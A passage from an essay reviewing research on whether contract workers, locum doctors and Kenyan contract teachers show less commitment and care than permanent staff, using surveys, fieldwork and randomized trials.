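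Pearce called the attachment "quasi-moral involvement". The phrase echoes the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's distinction between people who take part in an organisation for what they get out of it and those who do so because they believe in it. Pearce did not find more of this involvement among employees than among contractors. Guest (2004), in the review *Flexible employment contracts, the psychological contract and employee outcomes*, describes Pearce's result as no difference in commitment between permanent and temporary workers.

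This is a difficulty for Huntington's side, whose view implies that the contractors should have cared less about the organisation because they had less of a shared life with it. A later aerospace study by Pearce and Randel (1998), which Guest also reviews, adds slightly to the difficulty. The contract workers earned significantly more than the permanent employees, but the two groups hardly differed in job satisfaction, trust or performance.

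However, that later study included only 24 contractors, against 199 permanent employees. With those numbers, a researcher has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, which would mean that the average permanent employee scored higher than almost three quarters of the contractors. If the true gap were half as large, the researcher would miss it about seven times in ten. The lack of a difference therefore rules out a very large gap between the groups, but not a smaller one that an employer would still care about.

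Pearce also expected supervisors to give employees more of the interdependent tasks, those that require working closely with other people, when the group included contractors. Her results partly supported this. Employees who worked alongside contractors also described the organisation as less trustworthy. George's *External Solutions and Internal Problems* (2003) also examines how outside labour affects permanent staff.

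If supervisors give contractors the work that can be done alone, contractors will have fewer chances to help colleagues and will hear less about what is going wrong elsewhere. Someone who then counts how often each group helps may attribute the difference to character when it comes from the work they were assigned.

### How narrow jobs can look like weak commitment

Ang and Slaughter (2001) surveyed contract and permanent staff on software teams at a large transportation company, then interviewed both kinds of worker at three organisations. The contractors viewed their working environment more favourably than the permanent staff did, the opposite of what Ang and Slaughter had expected.

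Yet the contractors showed less in-role behaviour (the work their jobs required) and less extra-role behaviour (useful work that no job description requires, such as helping a colleague). Their supervisors saw them as performing less well and as less loyal, obedient and trustworthy. From the survey alone, one would probably conclude that the contractors were comfortable and did as little as they could.

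The interviews suggested instead that supervisors were deliberately giving contractors narrower jobs, which limited how well they could perform. Permanent staff then had to take on larger jobs to make up for it, which would explain why they thought less of the working environment.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a permanent developer and a contractor each report 80% of the faults they notice. The permanent developer works across the whole system and notices 20 faults in a month, while the contractor works on a single component and notices five. Their supervisor gets 16 reports from the permanent developer and four from the contractor. The two are equally conscientious, but the supervisor could easily conclude that the permanent developer cares much more about the product.

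The supervisor may then give the contractor even less to do. A contractor with a narrow job makes fewer reports, which lowers the supervisor's opinion of the contractor and seems to justify the narrow job. At the chemical plant, an engineer whose contract covered only the pipework might never have checked the size of the relief valve. The plant would not have received the warning, and the manager might still have complained that contractors don't look beyond their own task.

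Job design explains extra-role behaviour better than it explains in-role behaviour. A narrow job gives someone fewer chances to help others, but it shouldn't stop them from doing that job well. The supervisors may have judged contractors by what they expected of someone with a full-sized job, or some contractors may really have done worse work. Supervisors may also have given contractors narrow jobs because earlier contractors had let them down. Interviews can show that supervisors limit contractors' jobs, but they can't easily show whether the limits or the disappointing work came first.

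Guest advises some caution about the supervisors' ratings in Ang and Slaughter's study because, he reports, ratings of performance correlated very highly with ratings of obedience and trustworthiness. Supervisors may have let a general impression of each worker influence every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. If so, the low ratings for loyalty, obedience and trustworthiness are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

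Obedience is also a strange thing to want from a professional. If Doe, the consulting engineer in the NSPE case, had done his duty and reported his client, a manager at the client company would probably have rated him very low on loyalty and obedience. Careful and obedient workers behave alike on most days, and supervisors can judge both qualities fairly accurately. But their ratings become misleading when the supervisor wants to cut a corner.

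Supervisor ratings and questionnaires don't reliably show what workers do when nobody checks. Supervisors can rate only the conduct they see or hear about, and workers have a reason to describe themselves favorably.

### When temporary and permanent workers do the same job

If contractors look less committed mainly because their jobs are narrow, the gap should shrink when everyone does the same work. Chambel and Castanheira (2007), in *They don't want to be temporaries*, studied two Portuguese firms, a call centre and an electrical cable factory, where temporary and permanent workers had similar tasks, the same hours and the same supervisors. The firms hired the temporary workers directly, on contracts that could last up to three years in total. Of the 436 people in the study, 47% were temporary.

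Chambel and Castanheira asked the workers how they saw their relationship with the firm. An economic relationship is only an exchange of work for pay, and one statement used to identify it was "I do this job just for the money". A socioemotional relationship also involves support, training and a sense of belonging. The temporary workers who wanted permanent jobs described much the same relationship as the permanent staff, while those who preferred to be temporary described a more economic one.

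Workers with a more socioemotional relationship with the firm were more satisfied with it, and supervisors rated the more satisfied workers higher for performance and for taking an interest in the firm's affairs. The contract therefore seems to have mattered less than whether people wanted to stay.

This partly supports the job-design explanation. The call-centre and cable-factory work was simple and routine, and the workers had little control over it, so there was little professional judgment to observe. Many of the temporary workers also had a realistic chance of a permanent job, which gave them good reason to impress their supervisors, whatever they thought of the standards of the work. Wanting to stay might make an engineer more willing to help colleagues but less willing to tell the plant manager that a relief valve is too small.

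The findings about choice are also mixed, which is a problem for anyone who would rather hire people who like contracting. Among the Portuguese workers, those who had chosen contract work were more detached. Guest reports a similar result for American agency workers, where those who preferred temporary work were less committed to the client. Aerospace contractors who had chosen contract work, however, were more satisfied and more trusting. In another study that Guest reviews, supervisors saw no difference in performance between people who were temporary by choice and people who had no alternative.

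These studies probably disagree because people choose temporary work for different reasons. A student may take a call-centre job because it fits around lectures, while a specialist may leave a permanent post to work on harder problems. A client who asks applicants only whether they prefer contract work won't learn why they prefer it.

One study also provides direct evidence against a simple version of the job-design explanation. De Cuyper and a co-author compared 189 temporary workers with 371 permanent ones and tested whether autonomy or workload explained the effects of contract type on satisfaction, commitment and performance. If temporary workers were less committed because they had less freedom in their jobs, the effect of the contract should have shrunk once the researchers accounted for that freedom. They found no sign that either autonomy or workload explained the effects.

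Permanent workers with more autonomy were more satisfied and more committed, but autonomy predicted neither satisfaction nor commitment among temporary workers. Giving contractors more autonomy might therefore improve their attitudes less than a manager would hope. But having a say in how to do one's own work is different from having a broad job. Someone can have complete freedom over one small component and still know nothing about the rest of the system. Ang and Slaughter's explanation is consistent with this result, but it is based mainly on software teams and may not explain every gap between contracted and permanent staff.

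### Commitment to an employer, a client or an occupation

Reviewing many studies helps with small samples, but it can't fix a poor measure. The comparisons of organisational commitment (attachment to a particular organisation) in Guest's review are as follows.

| Workers compared | Commitment of the temporary or contract workers |
|---|---|
| American aerospace engineers | No difference |
| American nurses | No difference |
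| Nurses and other hospital workers | No difference |
| Part-time workers at one firm | Lower |
| Swedish hospital workers | Lower |
| Professional service workers in Singapore | Lower |
| British local government workers | Lower |
| Workers at four British organisations | No direct difference; somewhat lower after adjustment for background, most clearly among agency workers |

Guest concludes that workers on flexible contracts show the same commitment as permanent employees or slightly less. The studies that found no difference mostly surveyed engineers and nurses, who both train for a long time. Sociologists of the professions would predict roughly this pattern. It is only a hint, though, because the Swedish hospital workers fit it less well and some of the studies may have been too small to detect a difference. The American nurses are the most interesting case, because temporary and permanent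 nurses also described the quality of their care similarly. But these were the nurses' own reports, which would leave out any mistakes they didn't notice.

Combining different kinds of contracted worker can hide differences between them. Wilkin's (2013) meta-analysis, *I can't get no job satisfaction*, pooled studies with mixed findings on job satisfaction. The software company Cornerstone, in *Are Contingent Workers More Engaged Than You Think?*, describes what appears to be the same analysis, covering 72 studies and more than 230,000 workers. Contingent workers were slightly less satisfied than permanent ones overall, at least partly because agency workers were less satisfied. Contractors were about as satisfied as permanent employees. Satisfaction is different from commitment, and even more different from a professional ethos, but a client that judges independent contractors by the average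 for all contingent workers may be judging them too harshly.

Contracted workers can also be attached to more than one organisation. Guest describes a study by Benson (1998) of 55 Australian maintenance workers whose jobs had moved to an outside contractor. The contractor employed them permanently, but they were more committed to the client whose equipment they maintained. Support from supervisors and colleagues was associated with commitment to the contractor, while clear roles and adequate resources were associated with commitment to the client. *Organizational and client commitment among contracted employees* reports that temporary workers who felt supported by the client were more attached to both the client and their agency.

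So clients have some influence over how contracted workers feel about them, and may benefit from treating them well. In the Singapore study, contingent workers did less extra-role work on average, but the more committed ones did more of it, which was not true of permanent employees. A study of British local government found that support from the organisation had a stronger effect on extra-role behaviour among temporary workers than among permanent staff. In both cases, good treatment seems to have made more difference to contracted workers than to permanent ones. A manager who sees contractors doing the minimum might therefore check how the organisation treats them before blaming their character.

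Attachment to the client may improve safety by making contractors work harder, but it may also weaken safety by making them reluctant to report the client. Most of these surveys can't show which effect is stronger, because the researchers measured loyalty to an organisation but not to a line of work.

Researchers measure loyalty to a line of work, called occupational commitment, separately from loyalty to an employer. *The Construct of Work Commitment* (Cooper, 2002) treats commitment to an organisation and commitment to a career as different things and pools the correlations between them. Another meta-analysis, by Lee, Carswell and Allen (2000), found that people committed to their occupation tend to be committed to their employer too, depending on how compatible the two are. This makes sense, since someone who loves engineering will probably like a firm that lets them do it well. Loyalty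 to peers therefore needn't come at the expense of loyalty to the employer, as Moskos feared it would. But a correlation across thousands of ordinary working lives is very weak evidence of how an engineer will act when the plant manager wants them to ignore the valve.

Guest reports a 1995 survey in which Aronsson and Goransson asked 1,564 Swedish workers to weigh their preferred occupation against a permanent contract. Of the temporary workers already in their preferred occupation, 58% would have given it up for a permanent job in another one. Of the permanent employees outside their preferred occupation, only a quarter would have accepted a temporary contract to get into it. Most people seem to want security more than a particular occupation, which makes it doubtful that a vocation will keep skilled people in insecure jobs for long. But this is weak evidence that they work carelessly while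 they are there, because a nurse who would leave nursing for a secure office job may still check every dose.

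## Fieldwork and interviews with technical contractors and temporary doctors

Fieldwork on contracted workers relies heavily on interviews, so researchers hear about most of the workers' conduct second-hand. Much of it concerns technical contractors in American computing and locums, doctors who fill a post temporarily. The contractors have no licence and depend on people in their field who know their work. Locums hold the same licence as any other doctor but often work among people who have never met them.

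### Technical contractors during the dot-com boom

In autumn 1997, Gideon Kunda, Stephen Barley and colleagues began a two-and-a-half-year study of engineers, software developers, technical writers and other specialists who move from client to client, usually on contracts of three to eighteen months. They spent the first year observing three staffing agencies. Barley and Kunda's book *Gurus, Hired Guns, and Warm Bodies* (2004) draws on the study and on the life histories of more than seventy contractors.

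*Beach Time, Bridge Time, and Billable Hours* (Evans, Kunda and Barley, 2004) draws on interviews with 65 of these contractors, more than 300 hours of observation at agencies, and 80 hours of observation and interviews at client firms. About half of the interviewees had registered for an online seminar on contracting, and nearly all were committed to contracting for the long term, so the sample probably has too few people who tried it, disliked it and went back to a permanent job. Kunda, at least, had no obvious wish to flatter contractors. According to an attendee's notes, *Gideon Kunda on the social organization of temporary work in Silicon Valley* (2005), he had grown uncomfortable with the glorification of corporate culture in the early 1990s and of temporary work later in the decade.

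Many of the contractors had left permanent jobs because of how organisations treated them. More than half (54%) said they had grown frustrated with office politics, incompetent managers and unfair treatment, and 70% said they had considerably more autonomy as contractors. One programmer said an employee couldn't turn down a stupid engineering request, whereas a contractor could say, "This is dumb. I'm not going to do it." The programmer also thought clients took a contractor's judgment more seriously because the contractor could leave.

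This fits the earlier suggestion that independent contractors voice their views more freely than employees do. But the late 1990s were an unusually good time to leave a client. About a third of the contractors had never had an unwanted gap between contracts. One quality assurance technician left a client at noon, went online at half past one and had a job offer by four. Contractors who could find new work that quickly risked little by being blunt, and the same programmer might have been more tactful in a recession.

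The contractors' independence had drawbacks. In *Why Do Contractors Contract?*, an earlier analysis of 52 contractors in 1998, Kunda, Barley and Evans (2002) found that most earned more than they had in permanent jobs, but many felt anxious and estranged. Of the 65 contractors in the later article, 35% sometimes felt like outsiders at the firms where they worked.

Clients caused some of this estrangement deliberately. In 1996 an American court ruled that Microsoft had not distinguished properly between contractors and employees, and the company had to pay millions of dollars in back benefits. Other firms responded by giving contractors special badges and worse places to sit, and by avoiding any appearance of directing their work. A contractor who seems detached may be reacting to this treatment.

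Permanent employees were not necessarily secure either. *Itinerant Professionals* (Barley and Kunda, 2006) describes an older bargain in which American firms offered secure jobs in return for effort and loyalty. Since the mid-1980s, firms have repeatedly laid people off even when the economy was healthy, including many managers and professionals. If a professional ethos depends on a long shared life in one organisation, as Huntington's argument implies, many permanent employees may now lack the conditions for it too.

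### What contractors get from one another

An employer normally trains its staff, sets their pay and remembers how well they work. Kunda and colleagues found that networks within an occupation had developed to meet some of these needs for contractors, including training and wage-setting. Contractors kept up to date by asking specialists they knew, taking courses and going to users' groups, where people who work with the same technology meet. A mechanical engineer in the study by Evans and colleagues spent at least an hour a day learning about changes in software and hardware. One software developer had recently been spending almost half of their working time learning, and no client would pay for most of that time.

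Market demand strongly influences what people learn this way. The mechanical engineer wanted to know "what's in demand", which is sensible for someone who will soon need another contract. Contractors have good reason to learn a programming language that clients want, and much less reason to study how a system might injure someone, unless clients ask for that too. These networks also have less power than a medical board, because their members can stop recommending a bad contractor but can't stop that person from working.

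In "Contracting: A New Form of Professional Practice" (2006), Barley and Kunda treat contractors as professionals who practise outside any single organisation. This is close to Goode's idea of a profession as a community without a territory.

The reasons the contractors gave for working hard are some evidence against this view. Evans and colleagues searched the transcripts for signs that professional identity or love of the work explained the long hours and missed holidays, but only six of the 65 contractors gave such a reason. Many more talked about clients. One project manager worked about 70 hours a week for the first two weeks of a contract and billed for 40, hoping to be the last contractor the client would let go.

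This is only moderate evidence against a professional ethos among contractors, because the search concerned hours and holidays. Someone can go home at five and still refuse to sign off a dangerous design. People may also not think to mention a standard they take for granted. Evans and colleagues do list contractors' own standards of excellence among the reasons for unbilled work, though that isn't quite the same as long hours.

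One database administrator went further, telling the client when there was little left to contribute and offering to write documentation and hand the work over to someone who was staying longer. The administrator was acting on the commitment to passing on knowledge, even though this shortened a paid contract. But the administrator enjoyed time off between jobs, so the sacrifice may have been small.

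### How a reputation can stand in for an employer

Employers can watch people for years and then promote or dismiss them, but a contractor has often left before a client can do either. Reputation can partly make up for this if colleagues notice the quality of the work, someone later asks them about it, and their answer affects who gets the next contract. A contractor who expects this has a reason to be careful even if nobody on site is checking. The contractors told Evans and colleagues that they worked in "small worlds" where news of performance travelled quickly. One said of bad work that "it will get around and people will stop calling you."

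How much care this produces depends on how likely each step is. Suppose that a contractor cares only about money and could save an amount g by taking a shortcut. Reputation will prevent the shortcut if

g < d × a × r × L

Here d is the chance that the fault comes to light, a is the chance that people then trace it to the contractor, r is the chance that future clients hear about it, and L is the income the contractor would lose if they did. The following example uses invented figures, with L at $50,000.

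| | A program that crashes | A relief valve that is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fault comes to light | 80% | 2% |
| Chance that people trace it to the contractor | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that future clients hear | 50% | 50% |
| Expected loss | $18,000 | $250 |

The engineer will take a shortcut that saves $3,000 worth of work, but the programmer won't. An undersized relief valve may cause no trouble for twenty years. By then, the engineer has probably retired and few people at the plant will remember who checked it. Reputation is therefore weakest for rare, delayed faults, including many of the worst in safety-critical work.

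Clients also have to be able to tell good work from bad, but they often hire contractors because they lack the skill themselves. A plant manager can see whether an engineer is punctual and pleasant but may not know whether the pressure calculation is right. One technician told Evans and colleagues that if she stayed away at a critical moment, somebody would remember her as less dependable. That risk gives contractors a reason to turn up, but not to check their calculations. Other specialists can judge the work better, and some contractors found jobs through them, so their opinions also mattered.

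A more serious problem is that engineers can damage their reputations by doing the right thing. Evans and colleagues observe that clients gain power over contractors who need their references and can use it to demand more time than the contract specifies. A client could use the same power to demand silence. If the engineer reports the valve, the manager knows at once who did it. If half of the engineer's future clients hear that he or she is difficult, the expected loss is $25,000, a hundred times the expected loss from ignoring the valve, so an engineer who cared only about reputation would keep quiet.

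Reputation can replace some of an employer's supervision, but it can't replace a professional ethos. Reputation would do more for safety if specialists who understood the valve had more influence than the manager over the next contract.

A shortage of workers further weakens reputation as a check on poor work. During the boom, contractors risked little by refusing a stupid request or by doing poor work, because another client was waiting. Staffing agencies could help by keeping a record of each contractor's work across many clients, but contractors don't always stay with one agency. A systems administrator in the study usually switched agencies at the end of a job because the current agency wanted to wait until the contract ended before finding another.

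### Doctors with the same licence as their colleagues

In Britain, any doctor past the first year of postgraduate training can work as a locum. Locums need the same medical degree and licence as permanent doctors, a shared requirement that computing lacks. Comparing the two groups therefore helps to separate the effects of professional training from those of belonging to an organisation, though only partly. Locums vary widely in experience, and some hospitals suspect that doctors become locums because they can't keep a permanent post.

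For *'You're just a locum'* (2020), Ferguson, Tazzyman and colleagues interviewed 79 people in England between 2015 and 2017. Only eight were locums. The rest were 39 senior or permanent doctors, 25 managers and seven administrators. The project began as a study of how England regulates its doctors, who must periodically show that they are fit to practise. So many of the first 62 interviewees described locums as a problem that the researchers also interviewed people at locum agencies. Because most interviewees were not locums, the study is much better evidence of what others think of locums than of how locums behave.

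Permanent doctors mostly had a low opinion of locums, seeing them as less able and more interested in money. The locums said they wanted part-time work, more variety or an escape from stress, and one linked his recent heart surgery to ten years of extreme stress at work. The locums had an obvious interest in giving respectable reasons, and the permanent doctors were mostly guessing at their motives. But one locum agreed with part of the criticism, saying that many locums were "really substandard", which is more persuasive coming from someone in the group.

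Hospitals also kept locums out of activities that help doctors maintain their skills. One locum surgeon's permanent colleagues had an afternoon each week for meetings and teaching, while he got a list of minor operations. Another asked for feedback on his work and never received it. Some couldn't take part in appraisals or clinical audits, in which doctors check their results against a standard. A permanent consultant said that if only one junior doctor could practise a procedure, the chance would go to the regular team "rather than to a visitor".

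Each of these decisions is understandable, since the hospital is paying a locum to clear a backlog. Together they could gradually make the stereotype true. A locum who has spent ten years on hernias and endoscopies will probably be worse at major abdominal surgery than a colleague who started with the same ability. Ang and Slaughter found similarly narrow jobs among software contractors, but here the narrow work has a lasting effect on skill. Initial training can form a doctor without the current hospital's help, but it doesn't keep that doctor's skills up to date.

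The most worrying account came from a recruitment director at a locum agency. A hospital had asked a locum to leave after about a week. The locum knew he was struggling to adjust to the National Health Service (NHS) and kept knocking on the consultant's door to find out what he had done wrong, but the consultant hid in the office. The director said that doctors in this position may stop answering the agency's calls, leave the job off their CVs and register with another agency, which has no record of what happened.

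This is a single story from someone whose business competes with the other agencies, so it can't show how often this happens. But it is a useful example of how reputation fails. The doctor seems to have wanted to improve, as one would hope of a professional, and people at the hospital knew enough to help him. They removed him instead, and the next hospital would have had no warning.

### What hospitals pass on about locums

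A survey suggests that such gaps in information are common. Stringer, Ferguson and colleagues (2023), in *The use of locum doctors in the NHS*, surveyed the 191 NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services, and received usable answers from 98. Of these, 93 said how often they followed parts of the national guidance on locums.

| What the trust does | Always | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
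| Checks documents such as the licence to practise | 90.3% | 1.1% |
| Tells the locum and the agency or supervising doctor about serious incidents | 85.0% | 0% |
| Tells them about complaints | 74.2% | 0% |
| Provides an induction | 69.9% | 1.1% |
| Gives the locum feedback from colleagues when they leave | 6.5% | 29.0% |
| Writes a report at the end of the placement | 6.5% | 40.9% |

The trusts reported these figures themselves, so the true figures may be worse. According to their answers, trusts check who is arriving and report serious incidents but seldom write down how an ordinary placement went. A doctor who causes a disaster will probably have it recorded, but a weak locum or a very good one may leave with no record of how well they worked. One trust called the market "the Wild West" and said it was desperate to find people, so a poor report might not have stopped it from hiring someone.

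General practices, where patients see family doctors, seem to have a better arrangement. The 605 practices that responded to the survey *Locum doctors in English general practices* preferred regular locums who already knew their patients and routines. A practice that hires the same doctor every few weeks can see how the doctor's earlier decisions turned out, and the doctor has a reason to care about being invited back. But only 16% of the practices approached responded, and far fewer of those gave locums feedback than checked their documents.

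### Familiarity, exclusion and defensive practice

Ferguson and colleagues' later study, *Locum doctor working and quality and safety* (2024), is stronger because it was about locums from the start and included patients and nurses as well as doctors and managers. Between March 2021 and April 2022, the researchers spoke to 130 people in interviews or focus groups, in hospitals and general practices. The interviews give a fairly detailed picture of what could go wrong, but they can't establish whether patients are more likely to die under a locum.

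Participants thought that safe care depended on familiarity with the organisation, its staff and its patients. *Working arrangements for locum doctors pose significant patient safety challenges* (2024), a summary from the patient safety research centre NIHR GM PSRC, describes locums who couldn't get into computer systems or parts of the building when they arrived. The researchers concluded that even experienced locums were unlikely to work at their best in unfamiliar places.

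Allen, Ashcroft and colleagues (2024), reporting on the wider locum project in *The use of locum doctors in the NHS*, judge that harm probably came more often from working arrangements than from locums' competence or behaviour. That seems right for problems such as missing passwords. Interviews give weaker support for it as a general conclusion, because staff and locums each have reasons to blame the other, and few of them could know how a patient would have fared with a different doctor.

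Departments that relied heavily on locums also seemed to lack leadership, and their efforts to improve care were slower. Locums agreed that "an NHS run by locums" would be bad for patients. These findings give some support to the worry that heavy use of contractors weakens the organisation around them. However, Allen and colleagues found that organisations with lower ratings from the health inspectorate used more locums. Badly run departments may need locums because permanent doctors leave, so reliance on locums may be a symptom of poor management at least as much as a cause.

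Most of the locums described negative attitudes from staff and some patients, which discrimination over ethnicity or gender made worse for some. Locums also expected to be blamed if something went wrong, and some said this made them more likely to practise defensively, choosing treatment partly to protect themselves from criticism. Other staff thought that some locums avoided responsibility by leaving work for colleagues or putting it off, though colleagues may find it hard to tell whether a locum is afraid or lazy.

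Allen and colleagues analysed general practice records and found that locums ordered fewer tests and made fewer referrals than permanent doctors, but prescribed antibiotics and opioids more often. Extra tests and referrals are the usual signs of defensive medicine, so the pattern doesn't fit a simple account of defensive practice. The pattern could arise because locums expect never to see the test results, or because their patients have different problems. The analysis has no equivalent figures for hospitals, where locums may still practise as defensively as the interviews suggest.

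Allen and colleagues report that some locums also coped with poor inductions and little support by working for fewer organisations, avoiding certain places altogether, taking posts below their grade or limiting what they would do. A surgeon who refuses an operation because the team and equipment are unfamiliar may be doing what a good professional should, and losing work as a result, though a manager might call such choices a lack of commitment.

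### German locums on their duties to patients

Most of the English research examines how locum work affects care. *Locum physicians' professional ethos* (Salloch, Apitzsch and colleagues, 2018) deals more directly with how German doctors see their ethical duties. It is based on interviews in 2014 with 13 locums, who worked as independent contractors, and five permanently employed hospital doctors.

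The locums said being outsiders helped them put patients first. Germany began paying hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis in 2004, and senior hospital doctors complained that financial incentives were pushing them towards quantity over quality. The locums felt freer to ignore the hospital's finances and hierarchy when deciding on treatment. One said it was easier for him than for permanent staff to practise the humane, patient-centred medicine he had learned.

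If this is accurate, it is what one would expect when commitment comes from the occupation and the employer wants something else. But the locums were describing their own virtues, and the researchers didn't compare the treatments that the two groups chose. They also acknowledge that the interviews were unpaid, so the most money-minded locums may not have taken part.

The locums were also much more experienced, with a median of 21 years of work compared with six for the permanent doctors, most of whom were still junior. A specialist of 53 can defy a hospital's wishes more easily than a trainee of 31, whatever their contracts. A fairer comparison would use permanent specialists of the same age, who might be just as independent.

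The permanent doctors had mixed views of locums. One thought locums' relationships with patients were no different from other doctors', because locums often worked the same full week on the ward. Another remembered locums on night shifts who sometimes hadn't gone to see a patient who might have been in pain. This is one doctor's recollection, but it suggests that those locums didn't keep to the standard when few people were watching. The permanent doctors were more positive about locums as teachers. The locums were usually qualified specialists, and junior doctors learned from them when their own seniors weren't available. So contracted workers can pass on knowledge to permanent staff, even when nobody has arranged it.

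### Teams of strangers

Film crews show that people can work together safely without knowing each other for long, even though locums have trouble in unfamiliar hospitals. "Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips" (2006), by the organisational researcher Beth Bechky, describes her fieldwork with crews that form for a single production and then break up. Their members can start work almost immediately because each job involves much the same thing on every set. A grip, who sets up equipment such as camera supports, knows what to expect from a gaffer, the head of lighting, even if the two have never met.

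Bechky found that film crew members taught and maintained their roles through effusive thanks, polite corrections and jokes about who should be doing what. They also had to think about their next job, which depended on the good opinion of their current colleagues. A film crew is therefore a temporary organisation that draws on a lasting occupation, and someone with no experience of film sets wouldn't become a reliable grip just by receiving the title.

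"Team Scaffolds" (2015), by Melissa Valentine and Amy Edmondson, describes a hospital emergency department where any nurse might work with any doctor. Everybody had a clear role, but that wasn't enough to make people feel answerable to one another for a patient's progress, and they could find it risky to approach someone in another role.

The hospital then divided the department into small units, each with a set of roles and shared responsibility for its own patients. Whoever was on shift filled the roles, so the members kept changing. Staff began to help one another and to decide together which patients needed attention first. The time patients spent in the department fell by 40%. This suggests that the way an organisation arranges work can create a sense of belonging without a stable group of colleagues. It is weaker evidence about contracted workers, because people new to a unit weren't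 necessarily new to the hospital. They would generally have known where the equipment was and how to use the computer. Speed is also an imperfect measure of safety.

Clear roles can replace much of what colleagues normally learn about one another, such as who makes a decision and whom to ask for help. They work best when workplaces are similar. For this reason, Richard Lilford, a professor who wrote an editorial on the 2024 locum study, suggested encouraging hospitals to standardise their procedures, according to NIHR GM PSRC. He also proposed a proper induction and regular feedback to locum agencies, which would help supply the local knowledge and missing records that roles alone do not provide.

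Roles are less useful for hazards that no single role covers. *Outside insiders* (2019), a study of managers who work on contract, suggests that contract status may help technical workers profit from their expertise but hinder managers, who often have to bring other people's work together. Noticing a hazard can require the same broad view, which an engineer hired only for the pipework at the chemical plant wouldn't have. The plant could explicitly assign one contractor to check how the parts fit together. That contractor would have a clear duty to report the valve, but would still need the plant manager's goodwill to get another contract.

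## Experiments on contract status, oaths and professional identity

Employers almost never assign permanent jobs at random. They use contracts to cover short projects and shortages, and they offer permanent posts to people they want to keep. Workers choose too, and many would turn down a job if they were randomly assigned the arrangement they didn't want. These choices are partly why the German locums had so many more years of experience than the permanent doctors they worked with.

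Suppose a chemical company had several hundred engineering jobs to fill, found applicants who would accept either kind of contract, and drew lots to decide who got which. In the earlier example, experienced workers reported eight in ten of the hazards they met and novices four in ten. If half of the applicants were experienced, the draw would put roughly equal shares of them in each group. Both groups would then report about six in ten hazards, unless the contract itself made a difference. The draw would also balance qualities nobody had thought to measure, such as stubbornness. To compare the groups, the company could plant a harmless error in each engineer's paperwork and count how many in each group reported it.

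If contract work cut the share of engineers who reported the error from 60% to 50%, such a trial would need about 390 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Engineers who resented their contracts might also leave before researchers measured the outcome, which would reintroduce selection bias.

The closest experiment to this trial took place in Kenyan primary schools. Teaching isn't safety-critical work, since a teacher who misses a class doesn't usually put anyone in danger. But the researchers checked on teachers without warning, which tests conduct better than a questionnaire does.

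### Contract teachers in Kenya

Most teachers in Kenyan state schools are civil servants with secure jobs. *School governance, teacher incentives, and pupil–teacher ratios* (Duflo, Dupas and Kremer, 2015) studied a programme that funded one extra teacher at each of 70 randomly chosen schools, with another 70 schools as a comparison. The new teachers had the same qualifications as the permanent ones but earned about a quarter of the salary, on a one-year contract that the school committee could renew. Within the funded schools, first-grade pupils were randomly assigned to either the contract teacher or a permanent one.

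In 34 of the funded schools, the charity running the programme also trained the school committee for about 90 minutes. Parents learned how to interview applicants, check attendance and review the teacher's work before renewing the contract.

| Teachers | Found teaching at unannounced visits | Pupils' gain over comparison schools, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, comparison schools | 58% | – |
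| Permanent, funded schools without training | 42% | 0.04 |
| Contract, funded schools without training | 70% | 0.24 |
| Permanent, funded schools with training | 50% | 0.18 |
| Contract, funded schools with training | 79% | 0.22 |

A gain of 0.24 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. But a year after the programme ended, the gains had faded and were no longer statistically significant.

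The contract teachers did considerably more than their permanent colleagues when the ministry wasn't checking, the opposite of what Huntington's side would have expected. But the trial randomly assigned schools and pupils, not teachers' contracts. On average, the contract teachers were 27 years old with two years' experience, while the permanent teachers were 42 with more than 15. Contract teachers also had one class to themselves, whereas most permanent teachers moved between classes. A 27-year-old in an early job might turn up more reliably on any contract. The trial therefore controls for differences between pupils but largely not for the selection effect among teachers.

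The experiment gives firmer evidence about the permanent teachers. Schools were chosen at random to receive a contract teacher, so the programme itself probably caused the fall from 58% to 42% in the share of permanent teachers found in class. When teachers were at school but not teaching, the observers mostly found them drinking tea with colleagues or reading a newspaper. The fall supports the worry that hiring outsiders can worsen the conduct of permanent staff. It doesn't show that the outsiders' contracts were to blame, because no school received an extra permanent teacher instead, and staff may slack off whenever they get extra help.

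In the schools with training, pupils of both kinds of teacher gained about equally, even though the permanent teachers were in class far less often. Duflo and colleagues infer that permanent teachers can be very effective when they do teach. Pupils' scores are therefore a poor guide to the permanent teachers' commitment.

### Why the contract teachers worked hard

The contract teachers had a career incentive to teach well. By the start of the third year, 47% of those first hired had obtained civil-service posts, and a teacher whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher was 34 percentage points more likely to get one. Hope of a permanent job may therefore explain much of their effort, as it may have done for the Portuguese temporary workers who wanted to stay.

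Some evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Duflo and colleagues compare their results with those of a large trial by Muralidharan and Sundararaman in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Test scores rose by a very similar amount there, although most of the contract teachers lacked the training that civil-service posts required. Those teachers can't have been working to win such posts, but they may still have wanted to keep their jobs.

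People who want their contracts renewed try to please whoever decides on renewal. In Kenya, a committee made up mainly of parents decided, and they had good reason to want their children taught. At the chemical plant the manager decides, so the same incentive that got Kenyan teachers to come to class and teach would encourage the engineer to keep quiet.

The Kenyan trial contains a small example of this problem. In schools where parents had not received training, about a third of the contract teachers were relatives of permanent teachers at the same school. The relatives' pupils scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than other contract teachers' pupils. Where parents had received training, the difference disappeared. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only 68 contract teachers and relatives were not randomly assigned to schools. But it is what one would expect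 if contracted workers behave differently when the person protecting them isn't the person they are meant to serve.

### The same contract under a charity and a government

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether such results would hold when a government ran the programme. They randomly assigned 192 schools to three equal groups. The first group got no extra teacher. Each school in the other two groups got one contract teacher, with hiring managed by World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, in the second group and by the Ministry of Education in the third. Every new teacher had a fixed-term contract on terms that didn't depend on who managed the programme, so the trial compares managers rather than types of contract.

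Adjusted for the schools' scores before the programme, test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and by almost nothing (0.02) in the government's. Without the adjustment, the gains are nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.12. Adjusting is reasonable because the government's schools happened to start with higher scores, but the gap is less certain than it first appears. In the researchers' main comparison of pupils, the gap is significant only at the 10% level.

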